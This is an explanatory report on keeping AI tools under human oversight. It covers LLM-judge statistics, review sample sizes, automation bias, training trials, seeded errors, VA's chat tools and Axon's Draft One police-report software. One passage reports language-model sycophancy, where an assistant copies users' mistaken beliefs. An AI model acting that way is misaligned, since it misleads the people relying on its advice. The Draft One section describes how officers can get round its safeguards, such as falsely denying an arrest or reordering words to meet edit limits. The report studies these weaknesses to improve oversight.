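*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives several rules for using the method. People must check a random subset of outputs, because the correction depends on it. Nobody may use the notes from those checks to improve the judge's instructions, since the judge would then look better on the checked outputs than on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-checked outputs for each group the organisation compares, and treats 15 as the absolute minimum.

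Thirty notes are too few for the hospital to check. If 2% of notes are faulty, a random sample of 30 will contain no faulty ones about 55% of the time, in which case the team would learn nothing about what the judge misses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the checked set is small, and can be biased if the checked outputs differ from the ones in use.

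Arawjo also insists on the correction even when the judge seems to agree well with people. In simulations with yes-or-no grades, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still lead researchers to report a difference between two groups about 37% of the time when none existed, compared with 5% for a sound test. If the hospital compares notes from before and after a model update, and the new model writes in a style the judge scores more favorably, the error rate may appear to fall when it hasn't. The team therefore needs a human-checked sample from each period, and should keep the judge's version and instructions the same.

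Dorner and colleagues (2025), whose result Kohli describes, proved that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human checks by more than half.

### How many human reviews to keep

Before the month begins, the team has to decide how many notes people will read, and Kim provides a formula for this. The judge rates *N* outputs, and people rate a random subset of them. Because the team chose the subset, it knows each output's chance of selection, so the estimate stays valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly.

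Suppose the team wants the precision that it would get from *n** human reviews with no judge. *R*² is the squared correlation between human and AI ratings, from 0 (the judge is no help) to 1 (it predicts them perfectly). Rearranging Kim's formula, the number of human reviews needed is:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*n** − 1) / (1 − *R*²))

For a target of 200, this gives:

| *R*² | Human reviews with 2,000 AI ratings | Human reviews with 10,000 AI ratings |
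|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 182 | 181 |
| 0.4 | 125 | 121 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 61 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 21 |

The 65 reviews in the second column are Kim's own example. Improving the judge saves far more work than having it rate more outputs. However many outputs the judge rates, humans must still review at least *n**(1 − *R*²), which is 60 when *R*² is 0.7.

The formula can also be used to divide the reviews between groups. Kim considers two groups of 500 outputs, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The design with the fewest reviews has people read 33 outputs from the group where the judge is good and 61 from the group where it is poor, 94 in total. Reading 150 and 45 instead is no more precise and takes more than twice as many reviews. But in Kim's examples, the best division needs at most about 13% fewer reviews than reading the same share of each group, and the difference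 is often much smaller. The hospital could start with equal shares and adjust them once it knows where its judge is weak.

The weak point is *R*², which the team has to estimate from a pilot. If the team expects 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, the 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI ratings are equivalent to only about 106 human reviews instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low value. The method also takes one human rating as the truth, so if the reviewers miss a wrong dose, the corrected estimate won't reflect it either. The numbers come from the formula, not from a trial on real notes.

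### Monitoring one ability across several tools

A hospital may have other tools that summarise, such as one for discharge letters and another for patients' instructions. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose "capability-based monitoring", which combines results from every task that relies on the same model and the same ability. Older medical AI usually had one task and learned from one group of patients, so it made sense to monitor each model separately, but language models use the same abilities, such as summarising or translating, in many tasks.

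In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses three summarising tools that each occasionally leave something out, but too rarely to cause concern. When the hospital combines the reports on all three, it finds that they omit information when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes the problem by shortening the input.

Suppose the team gives each tool the same monthly drift check as the scribe, with 200 outputs and a usual error rate of 2%. If the rate doubles in all three tools, a combined sample of 600, with a similar threshold for investigating, would trigger an alarm in about 61% of months. At least one of three separate samples would do so in 63% of months, but separate samples would also produce a false alarm every three or four years, compared with about once in 30 years for the combined sample. If the rate doubles in just one tool, that tool's own sample would trigger an alarm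 in 28% of months and the combined sample in about 6%. The hospital would therefore need to check the results both separately and combined.

To keep the work manageable, Kellogg and colleagues suggest that AI judges screen outputs frequently and people review the cases they flag, with periodic human checks of the judges. Those checks have to include outputs that the judges passed, because people who see only flagged cases can learn about false alarms but not missed errors. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring, and that simple sampling with manual review may be enough for smaller organisations.

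Kellogg and colleagues have not tested the proposal. The hospital with three tools is hypothetical, and in the journal version, published in May 2026, they state that they did not generate or analyse any datasets. The proposal may also be difficult to apply to bought products, because a hospital can't group its tools by model if the suppliers won't name the model. And some faults don't come from a shared ability. The drop in accuracy at Wisconsin's hospitals came from a note template, and combining results from other summarising tools would not have revealed it.

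## Does training the staff reduce errors?

Few trials have tested whether trained clinicians notice more errors in an AI scribe's notes than untrained ones. The hospital already limits the scribe to people who have passed its course. If its quality team finds that clinicians keep signing notes with wrong doses, the team will have little trial evidence on whether better training would help.

### What the training covers

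A useful course would begin with the scribe's scope, so that clinicians know not to use it for children or for visits through an interpreter. It would then show the mistakes the scribe tends to make, such as wrong drugs, missing allergies and physical examinations that never happened. Clinicians would practise looking up every drug, dose and allergy from the draft in the transcript, then skimming the transcript for anything the draft left out. The second check is easy to neglect, because an omission leaves nothing in the draft to look up. They would also learn when to discard a draft and write the note themselves, and how to report a fault to the quality team.

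The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, publishes a list for people who apply AI results to individual cases. According to the ICO's *Task 5*, these people should learn:

- roughly how a machine-learning system arrives at a result
- where such systems fall short
- what people can gain or lose by using them, and why the final judgement should stay with a person
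- how to guard against biases in their own thinking, including too much and too little trust in the system

Much of the detail concerns systems that score or classify people, so it covers correlations and error bars that a doctor checking a visit note will rarely need. The last item is more relevant. The ICO pairs automation bias with "automation-distrust bias", in which people disregard good results because they are sceptical of the technology. It also warns that staff may go along with a system because they fear being blamed for disagreeing with it. Training can't do much about that fear if managers do blame staff for disagreeing.

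*Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop where hospital doctors in specialist training learn to check an AI answer for internal problems, compare it with outside sources and consider whether it fits the patient. They also learn to check more carefully when the clinical risk is higher.

Staff who know how to check AI output may still not do it. The UK Government's *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) gives the invented example of Sarah, a manager who uses AI to score job applications. Her employer offers optional training and requires her to review every score. She reads the scores and the reasons, finds them plausible and changes nothing. According to the toolkit, reviewers also need time, relevant expertise and the authority to challenge a result.

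### Why people miss errors

Automation bias affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

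| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group's accuracy still fell by more than a third. However, the experiment used simulated suggestions that participants thought came from AI, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a real product.

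Fluent text may make the problem worse, because a confident sentence reads the same whether it is true or false. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes fairly close to a direct test. Its 36 participants supervised a programming agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

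People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Time pressure has a similar effect, since checking takes up time the tool was supposed to save. If the scribe saves a doctor three minutes on a note, but properly checking the note against the transcript takes three minutes, using it carefully saves her no time.

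Rare errors are harder to notice than common ones. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in a task resembling X-ray luggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Part of it may come from answering too quickly, because people can catch some of their mistakes when they get a chance to correct their last answer.

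The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work. A laboratory differs from a clinic in other ways, but motivation probably doesn't explain the gap, since radiologists would presumably be more careful with what they believe are real patients.

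Nobody appears to have repeated the prevalence experiment with text written by a language model. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) studied a related case, in which people used detection software to look for rare cancers. Similar earlier work found that people miss more cancers when the software fails. Reading a note differs from searching an image, since a wrong dose looks just like a right one, but a doctor who has signed 200 good drafts in a row may well read the next one less closely.

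If the effect carries over, clinicians would miss a larger share of errors as the scribe improves. Suppose an update reduces the number of faulty drafts from 5,000 a month to 100, and clinicians' miss rate rises from 12% to 30%, as the radiologists' did. The number of faulty notes in the record then falls from 600 to 30. Patients are much safer, but the number of faulty notes falls only 20-fold, while the number of faulty drafts falls 50-fold. Adding a second reviewer may help less than the hospital expects. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of errors may tend to miss the same ones.

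### Trials of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether doctors with AI training could resist bad advice. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the rest got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

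Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the three sound recommendations in the second group did no harm, the loss on the three flawed ones was about twice the average loss across all six. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

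So these doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because all the doctors had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* can't show this either, because it reports a trial of 60 physicians who had all received AI training and differed only in whether they could use a model.

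Trials with an untrained group have mostly involved school pupils. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One gave only general information about ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and four of the recommendations were wrong.

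| | General text | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a right recommendation | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Wrong decisions out of eight, on average | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The small fall in accepted errors could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. The training appears to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell good answers from bad. With so few participants, though, the trial could have missed a real benefit. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced reliance on wrong advice.

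General suspicion does more harm when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. At the rates in this trial, the trained group would accept about five of the wrong ones instead of six, but reject about 365 of the right ones instead of 189. In a hospital, a clinician who distrusts a correct sentence might only spend a minute checking it, or she might replace it from memory and get it wrong.

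A longer course that included practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. In the workshop, pupils discussed faulty answers, predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it and revised it. Two days later, both groups worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem and left essential information out of half the prompts.

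The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher final scores. However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable rather than pupils at random. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less diligent than their classmates, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

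Training staff can also improve what a model writes. Language models tend to adapt their answers to what the user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people did survival ranking exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. After participants were trained to write prompts, the assistant copied fewer of their mistakes, but still copied some. Sycophancy matters more for a chat tool like Stanford's ChatEHR than for a scribe, which works from a recording.

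In several of these studies, people also rated how much they had learned, but these ratings are a poor guide to how well they perform. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people took an interactive course in which they played the part of a language model, and they rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 people in a control group did. Trust in AI fell in both groups. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not reliably predict how they behaved or scored. Even if clinicians rate the hospital's course highly, the hospital still needs to find out whether they catch more wrong doses.

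*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) described the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent, and these later trials haven't settled the matter. The hospital could run a better trial. Its course has room for only 25 of its 300 clinicians a month, so it could assign the early places by lottery. Trained clinicians and those still waiting would check the same practice drafts, some with known errors. The hospital would count how many errors each group found and how many correct passages each group changed, then repeat the test six months later to see whether any benefit had lasted.

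### Changing the work

The hospital could instead change how clinicians see and check the drafts. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, tested this with 72 physicians trained to use AI and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As before, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, but both groups received them. One group also saw a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

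That is good evidence that a warning at the right moment adds something to training. The physicians got both aids together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from the effect of the general figure. The ratings came from three language models of different families, and Kohli's panel of judges showed how often such models can be wrong together. If all three overlook a wrong dose, the light will be green, and a doctor may check that note less carefully than she would have without the light.

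*Adjust for Trust* (2025) showed users with high trust in the assistant arguments against its answer, and users with low trust arguments for it. When users answered test questions with a language model, the share of wrong answers that trusting users accepted fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and the share of right answers that distrustful users rejected fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Unlike the text in the Estonian trial, the arguments reduced both kinds of mistake. A hospital using this method would have to keep measuring each clinician's trust, which would be awkward on a ward.

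Another option is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), clinicians diagnosed prostate cancer from scans, and those who saw the AI's decision before making their own followed it more. Deciding first should protect people from bad advice, but it may also lead them to ignore good advice. The clinicians already relied on the AI too little, and feedback on their performance didn't significantly improve their results.

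A doctor can decide the most dangerous parts of a note before reading the scribe's draft, although writing the whole note first would make the scribe pointless. If she enters a new prescription in the prescribing system before opening the draft, software can compare the two doses and highlight any difference without relying on her to notice it.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. They argue that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case entirely to a person or entirely to the AI. The hospital could have doctors write the most complex notes themselves, but letting the AI scribe finish routine notes alone would leave nobody to catch a wrong dose.

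The scribe could make checking easier by playing the matching part of the recording when someone clicks a sentence, but the evidence from similar designs is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed what a task required and what an agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that written explanations don't consistently help either and can increase trust in a wrong answer. A link to the recording may work better than an explanation because the recording is independent of the model, but the hospital should test that before relying on it.

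Giving staff more time could also reduce errors. In the Estonian trial, students who spent longer on the wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but students who spent longer on the right ones rejected more of them. These are correlations, and slower students may have differed in other ways. In visual search, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the prevalence effect. An extra minute on each of the hospital's 10,000 monthly notes would take 167 hours, so the time may be better spent on notes with a new drug or a changed dose.

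### Seeded errors

To tell whether any of these changes work, the hospital needs to know what share of errors its reviewers notice. It can estimate this with seeded errors, because it has a full list of them. Real errors alone aren't enough, since nobody has a full list of the ones reviewers missed. If the quality team puts a wrong dose into copies of 100 notes and reviewers find 60, their estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The team can then use this estimate to correct its monthly error rate for the errors reviewers miss.

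Airports test their X-ray screeners with fake threats every day. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was artificial. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. Some police report-writing software also plants mistakes for officers to find.

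Seeded errors may make people more alert as well as measuring how alert they are. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only a tenth of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays and told students afterwards where the T had been, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. Mixing the added displays in with the ordinary ones worked as well as showing them in one block. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not just from the feedback.

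It has been hard to find anything else that works. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt with seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

The seeded errors have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os, extra displays of one letter mainly helped students find that letter. If the hospital seeds only wrong doses, clinicians may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing a missing allergy. The hospital's estimate of how many errors they catch would also be misleading. If clinicians notice 80% of wrong doses and 30% of omissions, and real errors are half of each kind, their true sensitivity is 55%, but a test with only wrong doses would put it at 80%.

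Too many seeded errors also distort the result. Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 drafts contain a serious error and the hospital seeds another 300. Clinicians then see four times as many faulty drafts as usual and may become more alert, in which case the test would overstate their normal sensitivity. Evans and colleagues added their cases slowly for this reason. Cancers rose only from about 0.3% of the radiologists' cases to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. They also inserted normal mammograms, which let them count false alarms.

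If each of the 300 clinicians gets one seeded error a month, the hospital can estimate the group's sensitivity to within about six percentage points every month, but it learns little about any one person. After a year, a clinician who has found seven of her 12 seeded errors could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 28% to 85%. That range is far too wide to justify disciplining anyone, and clinicians who fear discipline would have a reason to warn each other about the seeded errors.

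The most serious danger is that a planted error reaches a patient. Evans and colleagues guarded against this by using fictitious patients and blocking the cases from official interpretation. A doctor using a scribe would notice a fictitious patient at once, having just seen the real one, so the hospital would have to plant the error in a real patient's draft and have the software restore the correct text when the doctor signs. If the software failed, the hospital itself would have put a wrong dose into the record. It could plant only harmless errors, such as a wrong weekday, but doctors may check a weekday less carefully than a dose. Practice drafts and copies that only the quality team reads are safer, but people may read them more attentively than they read real drafts at the end of a shift.

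### Loss of skill

A clinician who can judge a draft today may become worse at it if the scribe does most of her writing. The ICO warns that relying too much on a system can erode the skills people need when it fails.

In some experiments, people who lost access to AI help did worse than people who never had it. Liu's *Study finds AI assistance reduces independent problem-solving ability and persistence* describes a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Some could use an assistant based on GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning. They then got fewer problems right and gave up more easily than people who had worked alone throughout. The Hechinger Report reports that students with ChatGPT at a Turkish high school solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on the later test.

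Both results fit the idea that people learn by doing the work themselves. But the Turkish students failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. In the fractions experiment, the people who worked alone had more practice before the final problems, and the others may have done worse because of the sudden change. Neither result shows what happens to a doctor who has written her own notes for 20 years and then uses a scribe for five. The concern is more immediate for new doctors, who might never learn to write a full note.

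The hospital could have every clinician write one note in 20 without the scribe. That would be 500 notes a month, enough to keep people in practice for days when the scribe is down. Each year, the quality team could compare some of these notes with the recordings. If the notes got worse, the scribe might be the cause, but so might busier clinics or staff changes. Newly trained doctors would need a separate comparison.

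### Testing whether oversight is real

Many AI rules require trained overseers, but an organisation can meet the formal requirements without overseeing its systems effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether overseers have had adequate training and been told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they notice its errors and override them correctly.

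A checklist takes little effort and can identify an organisation that has done nothing, but it can't distinguish good oversight from bad. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial would have passed an item on training, including the 22 who did worse after receiving flawed advice. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

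Activity logs give slightly better evidence. If a doctor signs a 400-word note three seconds after opening it, the log shows that they can't have read it. But keeping the note open for three minutes doesn't prove that they read it, because they may have been on the phone. Counting how often people override the system doesn't show how well they check it, because an override can be a mistake. The UK Government cites research in which 90% of judges' overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations increased bias.

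*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. An auditor can then count how often the AI led clinicians from a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it did the opposite. This method suits diagnosis because a biopsy may later show which answer was right. Visit notes usually involve no first decision to record, so seeded errors are more practical there.

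The conditions of the test affect the result. Radiologists missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory and 30% of the same cancers at work, so an exam at the end of a course, with errors in half the drafts, would probably overstate how well clinicians catch errors at work. A test during ordinary work is more realistic, but it costs more and carries the risk of planting errors in real notes. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding an empirical test when the checklist leaves doubt.

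Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a pass. Noticing 60% of seeded errors might be adequate for clinicians using an AI scribe that gets one dose in 10,000 wrong, but dangerous if it gets one in 50 wrong. A clinic with four doctors doesn't have the staff or the statistical expertise to run such a test. A professional body could help by publishing a standard set of practice notes with known errors and replacing them often enough that doctors don't learn the answers.

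## How have the safeguards worked together in practice?

Outside investigators have examined two deployments where organisations could combine several of these safeguards. In US veterans' hospitals, staff used both general chat tools and a purpose-built note-taking tool for some of the same work, but only the note-taking tool came with the full set of safeguards. US police departments bought a report-writing tool with many built-in safeguards, most of which they could switch on or off. The investigators did not count the errors in the finished documents in either case, and in both cases it was hard to tell which documents AI had helped to write.

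### Chat tools in US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general chat tools that they may use with patient information, VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in material such as the transcript of a visit, adds an instruction, and can copy the answer into the patient's record. VA is also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to the visit and drafts the note. In June 2026, the department's inspector general (VA OIG) published *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, which examined how VA managed these tools.

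VA classed only the scribe as high-impact under the White House memorandum M-25-21, so only the scribe had to have the memorandum's seven safeguards:

| | VA GPT and Copilot Chat | Ambient AI Scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General office work, including clinical work | Drafting visit notes |
| High-impact | No | Yes |
| Testing before use | None required; staff write their own prompts | Required |
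| Monitoring | No way to measure clinical use | Continuing checks on performance and harm |
| Training | General courses and tips | Training and assessment of users |
| Responsibility for errors | Left mainly to the user | Additional human oversight |

Two employees had built an app where colleagues could share prompts for the chat tools. The inspectors found 135 prompts in it and classed 79 as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. The note-writing prompts made up about 41% of all those shared, and VA considered this kind of work high-impact when the scribe did it. VA couldn't measure how often anyone used the prompts. The best indication of interest was that a discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days.

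VA did not select or evaluate the prompts, although the wording of a prompt can affect how many errors a model makes. Testing each of the 56 note-writing prompts on 200 visits would require someone to check 11,200 notes, while approving one good prompt and testing only that one would require checking 200.

VA OIG also reports that, in the study of 12,999 AI-written sentences, 44% of the invented statements were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If the errors were independent, about 12% of 20-sentence drafts would contain a major invented statement. The rate for VA's own prompts could be higher or lower.

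VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. A clinician can open a search result and see who published it, but to check whether a sentence in a generated note is true, she has to go back to the transcript or recording.

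The leaders could also point out that M-25-21 itself tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One of them said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This argument has some merit, because rewording an email doesn't need an impact assessment, and a ban on chat tools in clinical work might encourage staff to use unapproved ones. But the memorandum classifies uses of AI, so VA could have exempted emails and still applied the seven practices to visit notes, whichever tool drafted them.

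The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the originals. A general chat tool can therefore be used for narrow tasks with proper review, if someone organises both.

### Why VA couldn't trace the errors

VA and the Department of Defense share a system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

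AI may still have caused errors. VA could not identify which records staff had created with AI. A doctor who found a wrong dose in a colleague's note might not know that a chat tool had drafted it, and would probably report an ordinary medication error. The reporting form also had no category for AI. VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for one in 2025, but no formal decision followed.

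VA OIG issued its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in January as an early warning, because VA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The teams that introduced the chat tools hadn't coordinated with the patient safety centre, whose AI lead recalled only one meeting with the office responsible for digital health. One of the two teams leading the work, the National AI Institute, had three staff.

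In June the inspectors recommended that VA:

- define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks
- evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chat tools
- include AI in its existing patient safety programmes and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events

VA agreed with the second and third recommendations, and agreed "in principle" with the first. It promised guidance on testing, monitoring, training for particular uses and penalties for inappropriate use, and set a target date of April 2027 for all three recommendations. It had already added the patient safety centre to a committee that assesses AI, and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system.

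The action plan contains no interim limit on clinical use, so clinicians can presumably keep using untested prompts until the guidance arrives. The plan also includes "transparency mechanisms" but doesn't specify whether VA will label AI-written notes. Without labels, staff can use the new reporting category only when they know that AI was involved in an error. VA has completed its inventory of high-impact uses, but that inventory couldn't reveal a risk in a tool the department hadn't classed as high-impact.

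### Draft One and its safeguards

Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to thousands of US police agencies. Its Draft One software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a draft report. The model doesn't analyse the video. An error in such a report can be very serious because police reports are often the only official account of an incident, as the civil liberties group ACLU (2024) pointed out. A small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI to help write reports, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

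Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes safeguards much like those of the invented hospital:

| Safeguard | Setting | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use Draft One | Administrators grant it by role; by default, officers can use only recordings assigned to them | A department can let officers use any footage they have access to |
| Blocked incidents | By default, felonies and any incident with an arrest | Officers enter these details themselves, and a department can lift the block |
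| Seeded errors | Optional | The errors are absurd and easy to spot |
| Minimum edits, from 10% to 40% of the words | Optional | Moving words around counts as editing |
| Officer's signed statement | Required | An officer can copy up to half the draft, in short pieces, before signing |
| Keeping the AI's first draft | Off by default | The software doesn't save the edited versions |

The limit on incident types depends on the officer's honesty. If an officer has arrested someone and Draft One blocks the report, he can go back, answer that he made no arrest, and get a draft. The log records the incident details for each request, so a supervisor who checks it could discover the false answer. A police department could instead take arrest information from its booking system, as the hospital's scribe takes patients' ages from the appointment system.

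Draft One inserts deliberate errors into its drafts, such as a suspect whose fate depends on a game of rock-paper-scissors, and officers can't submit a report until they have removed them all. This may stop officers from submitting drafts they haven't opened, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a statement attributed to the wrong person.

In Heber City, Utah, an AI tool wrote in a draft police report that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). A police sergeant said this taught the department the importance of correcting the drafts. But an officer might not have noticed the mistake if the film had been a crime drama in which someone admitted to throwing away a gun.

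The minimum-edit rule has a similar limitation. In a 400-word draft, a 10% threshold requires changes to 40 words. An officer can meet it by moving a paragraph and leave a false sentence untouched. An officer whose draft is already accurate has to make pointless changes. The rule is probably still better than nothing, because it prevents officers from submitting a completely unedited draft.

Before submitting a report, the officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and believe it matches their recollection. The default wording adds that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. But Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports at least three times.

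Some staff can't check the draft against the original recording. Axon added a permission for viewing footage, and people in newly created roles don't have it by default. They can still read the transcript and use Draft One. If the transcript has the wrong name, the draft will probably repeat it, and comparing the two won't reveal the error.

Training varies by department. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida teaches officers to disclose at the end of a report that they used Draft One. Axon advises officers to describe events aloud and repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up the officer's voice best. That should make the transcript clearer, but if an officer repeats an answer incorrectly, the mistake could end up in the draft.

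Careful checking can also use up the time the software saves. The Heber City sergeant said AI saved him six to eight hours a week. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers tested Form One, an Axon tool that fills in names and addresses on forms. One officer complained that a form he used to finish in 30 seconds now took three minutes because of errors. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the product. Techdirt, a strong critic of the company, reports that police in Manchester, New Hampshire, were similarly disappointed with Draft One. If a department expects every officer to save hours, an officer who finds many errors may feel pressure to check less carefully.

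### Missing drafts and limited logs

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the software didn't save the AI's draft. An officer copied the text into a report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed, so nobody could later establish which sentences the AI had written and which the officer had added or changed.

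Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to save its drafts. An Axon product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike one typed in a word processor, has two authors. If an officer's testimony contradicts the report, the officer can blame the AI, and that is hard to disprove without the draft.

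The logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting. Administrators could look up one officer or one report at a time, but EFF found no way for them to export a list of all the reports written with AI. Lafayette's police told EFF that they couldn't produce such a list. Palm Beach found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for "Draft One", because its officers had to include those words in each report. Frederick's police could find the reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after they turned it off, according to EFF's guide to requesting these records. Axon was tracking the reports internally and eventually gave Frederick code to extract the list.

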